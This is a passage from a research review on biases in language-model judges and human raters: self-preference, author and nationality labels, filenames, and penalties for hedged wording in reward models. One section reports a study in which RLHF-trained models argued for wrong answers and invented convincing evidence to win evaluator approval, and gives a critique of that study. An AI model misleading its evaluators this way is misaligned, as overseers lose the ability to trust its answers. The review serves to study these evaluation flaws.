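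Chae and colleagues removed this effect with a statistical model that estimates how harsh each judge is and how good each model's selections are. They then tested whether judges scored their own selections higher than those two estimates predict. Eight of the ten judges, taken together, did not, with an estimated self-preference of 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores. With these two included, the estimated self-preference was 0.18 points. This probably isn't real favouritism, because a judge that gives everything high marks will appear to overrate its own selections if other judges score them low. When Chae and colleagues allowed the size of the effect to differ between judges, the average across all ten was no longer statistically significant. However, the effect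 varied a lot between judges, so some may favour their own selections while others may underrate theirs.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that judges favor what is familiar, since a model's own selections match its tastes. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns predictable wording, and all the wording in this experiment came from the same 200 sentences. It shows that a judge doesn't automatically favor choices like its own, but gives little evidence about whether judges favor predictable wording.

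### What is left

The amount of self-preference that remains depends on the control. When answers are checked against a key, strong models usually choose their own because they are correct, but they also show a clear tendency to stick to their own mistakes. Most of that tendency disappears when those mistakes are compared with other models' mistakes, though not in some large models. When the prose is removed, the average preference disappears. These results are better explained by judges responding to something in the text, such as familiar wording or reasoning that persuades them, than by judges recognising their own text. The remaining preference still matters for rankings. It also persists in current models: in October 2026, Popov detected some self-preference when judges scored texts written by LLMs.

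### Telling the judge that the work is its own

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whose work they were scoring, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored nearly equally in the first experiment. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. They then showed the judge every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the choice of "another language model". The table shows the average scores.

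| Who made the selection | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Describing a selection as the judge's own or as another model's changed the score by more than 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own. Compared with their earlier scores without a description, six judges raised their scores for "their own" work and lowered them for "another" model's work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "their own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another" model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for "another" model's work more.

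Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024. When they labeled each summary with its source, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries on XSUM was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89. Those labels named particular models, so GPT-4 could have been responding to a model's reputation. Chae and colleagues' labels named no model, so a model's reputation can't explain their result.

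The effect also appeared in a task closer to peer review. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a similar style. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The actual author again made no detectable difference to the scores.

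An ordinary LLM judge doesn't get such a description, so this effect can't explain why judges chose their own unlabeled answers in the earlier experiments. It is more relevant when a developer asks a model to criticize and improve its own draft, because the prompt or conversation often makes clear who wrote it.

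## Does naming the source of a text change its score?

Naming the source of a text usually changes how an LLM judge scores it. The average change is often only one or two percent of the scale when the judge scores a single text, but it can be large when the judge chooses between texts with different source labels. The change also depends on the text, so a label with no effect on average can still raise one author's score and lower another's.

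A source label identifies who or what wrote a text, correctly or not. Judges give higher scores to work labeled "your own", as the ten models tested by Chae and colleagues did. Other labels name a person, a nationality or a particular model, or identify the writer only as human or AI.

### Human or AI

The largest effects come from a test of literary style in *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025; originally titled *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*). The test used English translations of 30 exercises from the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each exercise, and thirteen models then chose which version better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some trials had no source labels, some had correct labels and some had the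 labels swapped.

Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped, crediting it to a human. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between the last two figures, 34.3 percentage points. Because this measure compares opposite labels, it is about twice the effect of adding labels to an unlabeled pair. All 13 models favored the version labeled as human, and so did people who did the same task, though by only 13.7 points.

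The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the bias might have come from Queneau's fame. To check, Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large as before with both pairs of labels.

In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged every model's versions against Queneau's. The bias was 25.8 points, and swapping the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that about 29 verdicts in 100 moved toward the version with the human label and about 3 moved away from it. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, but random changes would go both ways about equally often.

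The label affected judgments even about a rule that anyone can check. One exercise bans the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times in its version. The judges in the first experiment chose that version in 11 of 38 trials with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. Language models are poor at spotting individual letters, so the judges may not have noticed the mistakes.

The judges' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under correct labels but called the same words excessive when the labels credited them to an AI. When a judge argued about clarity under both sets of labels, it switched sides in 9% of pairs, compared with 30% for arguments about obeying the exercise's rules.

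Judges also give higher scores to texts labelled as human-written when they score one text at a time. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had four models fill in 3,600 questionnaires about three Italian children's stories, which ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. The prompt attributed each story to a human, an AI or both together. On a seven-point scale, the models gave the stories an average of 5.34 for beauty with the human label, 5.25 with the joint label and 4.92 with the AI label.

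The gap was wider when the models rated, from 1 to 5, whether a story could win a literary prize. The average was 3.09 with the human label and 2.35 with the AI label. This gap is weaker evidence of bias, because a prize jury might well reject a story for being AI-written, regardless of its quality.

Answers to yes-or-no questions about the stories' content barely changed with the label. The models reported violence 33.0% of the time with the human label and 30.7% with the AI label. Labels may matter less when a question has a fairly objective answer. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Label Over Logic?* that three models' ratings of logical fallacies stayed largely stable across human and AI labels. But the banned letter is an exception, and a yes-or-no answer can miss a small change in a model's judgment.

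### Named models

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no source labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels.

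The table shows how often Claude voted for its own posts. The posts are the same in every row.

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Claude | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | 54.2 |
| Gemini | 18.5 |

Claude voted for its posts most often when they appeared under its own name. This could reflect self-preference or the product's reputation, because a model's name shows a judge both whether the text is its own and which product wrote it. If Claude has a good reputation, Claude might favor its own name for the same reason any other judge would.

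Gemini's votes help to separate self-preference from the effect of a name's reputation, because its own name seems to have a poor reputation. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes when they had no labels, 11.3% when they carried its name, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. A judge that simply favored itself would have voted for its posts more often when they carried its name. ChatGPT also voted less often for its own posts when it saw the true labels, and more often for Claude's.

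A better measure of self-preference would compare how much a judge's scores change when a text carries its own name with how much other judges' scores change for the same name. If the other judges raise their scores by five points for texts labeled "Claude" and Claude raises its scores by eight, only the extra three points suggest self-preference. Three judges are too few to estimate this well.

The votes also make it hard to tell a bonus for one name from a penalty for another, because each judge's votes add up to 100% and the labels on all three posts changed together. Claude gave Gemini's posts 7% to 12% of its votes when the posts had no labels and none when they had true labels, so at least half of the 13-point rise in Claude's votes for its own posts could have come from votes that Gemini lost.

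False labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points but the ratings by no more than 12, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The judges and posts were the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the voting format. Yagubyan found a similar gap between pairwise and pointwise judging. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only ten titles and no margins of error.

### Nationality

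In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale tested how judges respond to an author's nationality. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. For each of 24 topics, from vaccine mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty, each model wrote 50 short statements of the right position to hold.

Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It did so ten times, each time with a different description of the source:

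- no source;
- a person, or a person from the United States, France or China;
- an unnamed LLM, or one of the four models by name.

The experiment produced 192,000 ratings. When no source was named, each judge's average agreement with each model's statements was above 90%. The four models come from the United States, China and France, so this high agreement is good evidence that they don't each promote their own country's views, at least on most of these topics.

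Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, reacted most, with an average drop of 6.2 percentage points from its ratings without a source. The drops were larger for three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza):

| Judge | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
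| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek's drop was uneven even within these three topics. Its agreement fell by 23 points on Ukraine and rose by 1 point on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points to give an average change of −24.4 points. Taiwan therefore accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's drop across all 24 topics. On environmental topics, Germani and Spitale found no bias against Chinese authors. The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, mentions drops of "up to 75 percent", which is far from typical.

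Two examples suggest that the models lowered a statement's score when it didn't fit the source's nationality. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favor of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't match the American system.

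In these examples, the judges seem to have scored the statement on whether someone from that country would say it, instead of whether it was right. That is still a bias, since the statement hadn't changed. But it is weak evidence that LLM reviewers would mark down a chemistry paper from China, because there is usually no national position on chemistry for the paper to contradict.

Attributing a statement to an unnamed LLM barely changed agreement, which fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three of the models and rose by 0.6 in o3-mini. An AI label can therefore strongly affect a choice between two literary passages while having almost no effect on the rating of a political statement.

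### The same text under different filenames

In 2026, some leading economics journals began checking manuscripts with Refine.ink, an automated reviewing tool. Popov, an economist, wondered whether even a filename could affect such a check. In his first study, described earlier, three LLM judges scored the writing in four of his own texts. The filename either gave no author or ended in "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini".

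The table shows how each name changed the average score compared with the file with no named author. The figures follow from Popov's published comparisons.

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own name | Rival models' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

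All three judges gave higher scores to files with a person's name than to files with no name. GPT and Gemini gave lower scores to files with a model's name, while Claude gave higher ones. Claude scored files with the human name, Sergey, about as high as files with a model's name, and scored files with no name lower. Popov concludes that Claude preferred model names to human ones, but he compared the model names with an average of Sergey and no name.

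Most of these shifts are small, at 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but every score fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and the shifts were much larger for some texts. On an extract from a popular book, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring filenames was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. These gaps compare the most extreme filenames, so they aren't typical, but 0.85 points is almost half the distance between the texts that Claude rated highest and lowest.

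Three scores (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) also made up 76% of Claude's replies. An average rise of 0.2 points therefore means that most scores stay the same and a few jump by a point or so.

Popov wondered whether his results were peculiar to the four human-written texts, so he ran a second study on texts written by LLMs. Models from the same three companies each wrote 30 pieces, including academic texts, essays and reports. Each judge scored every piece 12 times under each of eight filenames, which gave 25,920 scores in total. The new filenames were "from_Catherine" and "v2", which names no one.

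This time, all three judges scored files with a model's name lower than files with a person's name, by 0.11 points for GPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. The difference was small but very consistent. With GPT and Gemini, files with a person's name scored higher on all 30 topics.

Popov found that the actual writer mattered more than the name in the filename. When no author was named, Gemini scored texts from its own company 0.55 points higher than expected given the judge's strictness and the writer's quality. GPT scored its own company's texts 0.34 points higher, and Claude scored its own company's 0.28 points lower. Putting the judge's own name on its company's text, instead of a rival's name, added 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT and Claude. Chae and colleagues found that the label mattered more, but their main experiment had no model-written prose, so judges had no text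 from their own company to prefer.

### When opposite shifts cancel

This table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored Chen's file than Sergey's in the first study.

| Judge | Teaching assignment | Book extract | Chess article | Exam answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
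| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |

When Chen was named as the source, Gemini scored the exam answer higher and the book extract lower, and the increase offset most of the decrease. Claude's own name also had opposite effects on different texts. Compared with rivals' names, it raised Claude's score for the exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered its scores for the book extract and the chess article by 0.56 and 0.49. The average change over the four texts was −0.10.

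Popov divides each label's effect into two parts. Persistent bias is the label's average effect over all documents, and document-specific bias is how far its effect on one document differs from that average. For Gemini, the persistent difference between Chen and Sergey is −0.05. The document-specific part is +0.29 for the exam answer and −0.30 for the book extract, which brings the book extract's total difference to −0.35.

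He then calculates how much of the total variation caused by labels is persistent. Random noise in the scores can look like document-specific bias, so he estimates the noise from repeated scores and subtracts it.

| Judge | Persistent share, human-written texts (%) | Persistent share, LLM-written texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62 | 63 |

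The first column is very imprecise because it covers only four texts, and Claude's true share could be anywhere from 10% to 88%. The second study narrows that range to 13–26%, so for Claude, at least about three quarters of the variation caused by labels depends on the document.

This matters because most authors care about the score of one paper. An audit that finds no average penalty for a name shows that people with that name don't lose out as a group, at least on texts like those audited, but a particular author's paper could still get a different score under another name. Document-specific bias is also harder to correct. An editor could add back a constant penalty of 0.05 points, but no single correction would work for both the book extract and the exam answer.

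It is less clear that the names themselves cause much of the document-specific bias. LLM judges can react to trivial changes in a prompt, and perhaps any new filename would have raised some documents' scores and lowered others'. The "v2" filename could help test this, but Popov gives no separate estimate of its effect. If "v2" moved scores as much as "Chen" did, the judges would be unreliable without being prejudiced against anyone, though authors whose scores fell would be just as badly off.

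Popov tested only a few labels, which he chose ad hoc. One Chinese name and two European ones can't show how a judge treats whole nationalities. He also asked only about writing quality, while a tool such as Refine.ink checks a paper's technical content.

The biggest limitation is that Popov put the filename and the document in the text of the prompt. He did this because he sent his requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models but removes the names of uploaded files. To see whether this mattered, he scored the exam answer again with Claude in two other ways. The table compares a file labeled "Claude" with one that named no author.

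| How Claude received the text | No author | "Claude" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, through Claude's own software | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, through Claude's own software | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

The label raised the score in the first setup, had no effect in the second and lowered it in the third. This was a quick check with one model and one document, but it suggests that whether a label raises or lowers a score can depend on the software around the model. A journal would have to test its own reviewing tool to learn how filenames affect its scores.

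## Do human raters reward confident wording?

Human raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident to ones that sound unsure, and they miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. They seem mainly to penalize hedging, and there is little sign that they reward emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

Developers use people's ratings to compare models, as Chatbot Arena does with its users' votes, and to train them. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the answers of the model being trained. If raters favor confident wording whether or not the answer is right, that model can earn a higher reward just by sounding more confident.

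### Errors in assertive answers

Assertiveness is how confidently a text is worded, whether or not it is correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied it by giving an extra instruction, which raters couldn't see, to five models that summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain response, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one. Two others varied complexity by asking for either simple language, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms. The baseline had no extra instruction.

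Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of the 1,500 outputs, rated their assertiveness and complexity, and looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues also labeled 300 outputs themselves, to serve as expert judgments. The table shows the share of outputs each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Extra instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
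| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 |

In every version, crowdworkers marked fewer outputs as wrong than the experts did. The gap was widest for assertive outputs, where crowdworkers marked about one in 45 as wrong and the experts marked one in four. Crowdworkers also thought cautious outputs contained more errors than assertive ones, while the experts found the opposite. Complexity did not significantly affect how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

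The experts' figures are imprecise because the samples are small. The figures are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs, 12 in 59 baseline outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates may not differ much. The experts were also the researchers running the study, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But a gap as large as 2.2% against 24.6% is hard to explain by chance.

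The cautious instruction changed the content of the models' answers as well as the wording, which is a bigger complication. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Cohere's Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues report similar conclusions with refusals included. Excluding refusals removes about a quarter of the cautious outputs, and the remaining ones may be responses to easier requests. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

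The experiment shows clearly that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers. Because it is not a counterfactual audit, in which only the wording would change, it does not show how many errors they would have caught if the same answers had sounded less sure.

Lack of time may be part of the reason. Crowdworkers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

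Overall quality scores have the same weakness. In another experiment in the paper, a factual error lowered an output's score much less than a refusal did. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, although this could partly be because better answers sound more assured.

### From raters to trained models

Raters' dislike of hedging affects a model only if the reward model learns it and the trained model then hedges less. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of each step in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They compared "strengtheners" ("I'm certain it's…"), "weakeners" ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") and plain statements.

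One study examined four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Weakeners, which express uncertainty, appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so raters didn't reward emphatic certainty. These differences are small, and they don't prove that raters objected to the wording. A model may hedge more when its answer is poor, and raters would reject a poor answer anyway.

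Zhou and colleagues' test of the reward model avoids this problem. They gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the differences can only come from the wording.

They also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the later ones used more strengtheners. This is consistent with RLHF passing on raters' dislike of hedging, but the versions may differ in other ways. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on the same answers, with the penalty for hedging removed from one copy's ratings.

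Recent reward models still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and four close to the state of the art. They compared direct answers ("The answer is…") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). A reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. But all five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

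Fein and colleagues then measured the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The original scores had evidently depended on the hedging phrase itself and not only on doubts about the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward models learned this from human raters.

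### Liking an answer and believing it

A rater can give a confident answer a high score without believing it, perhaps because hedges are tedious to read. Believing a wrong answer is a separate problem, which affects users as well as raters.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly measured whether people believed a model's answers were correct. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long story correctly, or ten minutes to decide whether its program worked. They earned more for correct decisions. For the story questions, the model also had to argue for its answer, and the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one trained for this task. The table shows the effect of RLHF. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong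 both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF (%) | Wrong answers approved after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the share of correct answers barely rose. Confident wording is at most part of the explanation. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Chen and colleagues had also found that fake references sway human judges. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

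Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with this conclusion. The model had to answer questions about stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them to 482 tokens. This left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it couldn't tell which answers were correct. A model trained this way can learn to argue persuasively but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

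Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They didn't retest the other two setups or repeat the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The study is still good evidence that people can be persuaded by a well-argued wrong answer, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models that exploit this.

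Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of wording on belief by showing 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time whether the reply began with a strengthener or a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time when it began with a weakener. If readers already take a plain statement as confident, "I'm certain" adds little, which may be why raters don't reward it.

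In a further experiment with full answers and feedback, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. Even after the AI's wording began to match its accuracy, these participants made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group whose AI had at first been too hesitant.

Hedging an AI's wrong contributions can help people reject them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI accepted 59% of its wrong contributions. When the researchers added hedges to only those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. But an AI's uncertainty doesn't match its errors exactly. When the hedges followed that uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and had no significant effect.

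### Do people prefer calibrated wording?

People who dislike hedging in general may still prefer an answer that hedges only where it should. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MetaFaith* with instructions that ask a model to reflect on how sure it is and word its answer accordingly. To check whether the wording fits, they compared how decisively an answer states each claim, from 0 to 1, with how consistently the model repeats that claim in 20 fresh answers. For example, if a model flatly states a birth year (1.0) but only half of its fresh answers agree (0.5), the gap is 0.5. An answer's faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap over its claims.

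Human judges preferred the answers written under these instructions 83% of the time, which is evidence that people don't always choose the more confident answer. The strength of that evidence depends on what the other answers were, and the paper describes them in two ways. The abstract calls them the model's original answers, while the introduction calls them answers to a simple request to express uncertainty. If the introduction is right, the result shows that people prefer well-placed hedges to badly placed ones, but not that they prefer hedged answers to unhedged ones.

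Everyone interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) considered it important to know how sure a chatbot is, though one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer. The interviews are consistent with the preference data, because someone can value a warning that an answer may be wrong and still give that answer a lower score.

### LLM judges and hedged answers

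LLM judges also penalize hedging, in some cases severely. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o add expressions of certainty (strengtheners) or uncertainty (weakeners) to answers that people had marked as right or wrong. Five LLM judges then marked each answer against a reference answer. The table shows what share of 844 correct answers they accepted.

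| Judge | Plain (%) | With strengthener (%) | With weakener (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Like Zhou and colleagues' raters, the judges didn't score answers higher for containing strengtheners. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge that didn't penalize weakeners here, but it did penalize them when choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one. It chose correctly 92.9% of the time when both answers were plain and 86.3% when only the correct one contained weakeners.

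Some weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…", were strong enough that a judge might reasonably refuse to count what followed as an answer. But people given the same task were hardly affected. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They judged only 100 answers in each version, which is too few to rule out an effect as small as Llama 3 70B's but enough to make one as large as GPT-4o's unlikely.

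This is consistent with the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers had to find the facts for themselves. Lee and colleagues' human judges had the correct answer in front of them, so they didn't need to use confidence as a clue.

The penalty can reverse a ranking of models. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added weakeners to those answers, the share fell to 22.8%.

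Newer judges appear to be less influenced by confident wording when they can identify the correct answer. The three that Yin and colleagues tested seldom chose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, but they could identify the correct answer to most of the questions. Wording may influence judges more on questions they can't answer.

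## Why do models respond to these cues, and do they say so?

Models probably respond to status cues because the text they learned from links status with quality, though the evidence for this is indirect and some of it is inconsistent with that explanation. A model's own account of its verdict rarely settles whether a label influenced it, because some judges never mention a label that changed their verdict and others mention labels that had no effect.

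### What models associate with prestige

If a model has learned that prestigious universities go with better work, this should show up in other tasks too. Howell and colleagues checked by having a model invent academic careers. They took the 40 names, four universities and ten fields from their audit and generated five CVs for each combination, 8,000 in all. The table shows the averages. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.)

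| | Harvard and Stanford | The two lesser-known universities |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| Citations per paper in its first year | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Journal impact factor | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The odds of having tenure, a permanent academic post, were about 26 times as high at the two famous universities. Tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions, according to the national statistics that Howell and colleagues cite, so the model wasn't just repeating facts about academic careers. It seems to have given people at famous universities more of everything desirable. Much of the gap in publications may come from the tenure mistake, since CVs with tenure averaged 64 publications and those without it averaged 14.

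The CVs are weaker evidence about the audit. They came from GPT-4.1 nano, while the reviewer in the audit was GPT-4o-mini, and two models from the same company can have different associations. The CV prompt also told the model whether each university was prestigious and asked for citation figures that were realistic given that prestige, so some of the gap may come from the model following those instructions.

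The same CVs allow a rough check on whether such associations explain the audit's scores. The gap in publications was about five times as large between famous and lesser-known universities (24) as between men and women (5). The editor's penalty was also about five times as large for a lesser-known university (1.0%) as for a woman's name (0.2%). But people with Asian names had about ten fewer publications than people with White names, the largest racial gap, and the editor didn't score papers under Asian names lower. If the two models share their associations, a model can link a group with weaker careers without scoring that group's papers lower.

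### Combining an expectation with a reading

Suppose a reviewer expects papers from one institution to deserve a 7 and papers from another to deserve a 5. Statisticians call an expectation like this, formed before seeing the evidence, a prior. The reviewer then reads a paper that looks like a 6, but its reading is imprecise. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the two:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × prior

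With equal weights, the paper's estimated score is 6.5 if it comes from the first institution and 5.5 if it comes from the second. If the reviewer instead gives its reading a weight of 0.9, the estimates are 6.1 and 5.9, so the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.2 with the same priors and the same paper.

Economists use this formula to explain why an employer might pay equally able people differently. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), a paper on college expansion in India, describes an employer who combines a prior belief about a group of graduates with a noisy signal about one of them, and who relies more on the prior when the signal is noisier. The prior can also be wrong, as the CV model's was about tenure. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that better information about individual workers reduces the influence of such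 mistakes.

An audit measures only the final gap, which is the difference between the two priors, multiplied by the weight the reviewer gives them. Priors of 7 and 5 with a weight of 0.1 produce a gap of 0.2, and so do priors of 6.2 and 5.8 with a weight of 0.5. A small gap could therefore come from a reviewer that has strong prejudices but reads carefully, or from one that has mild prejudices but reads badly.

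The formula describes how a sensible evaluator would behave, and a language model may not behave that way. The formula is useful because it gives a testable prediction that status cues should matter more when quality is hard to judge.

### Do cues matter more when quality is hard to read?

The evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' models relied on an author's reputation almost as much with the full paper as with the abstract alone. *AMEL* (2026) fits the prediction better, but it studied earlier messages in a conversation, not status cues. Those messages biased a judge's later verdicts most on ambiguous items, about half as much on clearly positive ones and not at all on clearly negative ones.

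In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models each judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after each pair gave labels about the author or the text, for example that an educated person had written one answer and an uneducated person the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much the share of verdicts for the first answer changed. Averaged over all labels, the share moved by 23 percentage points for stories and 18 for factual answers, which fits the prediction if literary quality is harder to judge.

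Date labels showed the opposite pattern. When the labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, at least five of the six models shifted more on the factual answers. That makes sense, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and a story can't be. A label's effect evidently depends on how relevant it seems as well as how hard the text is to judge.

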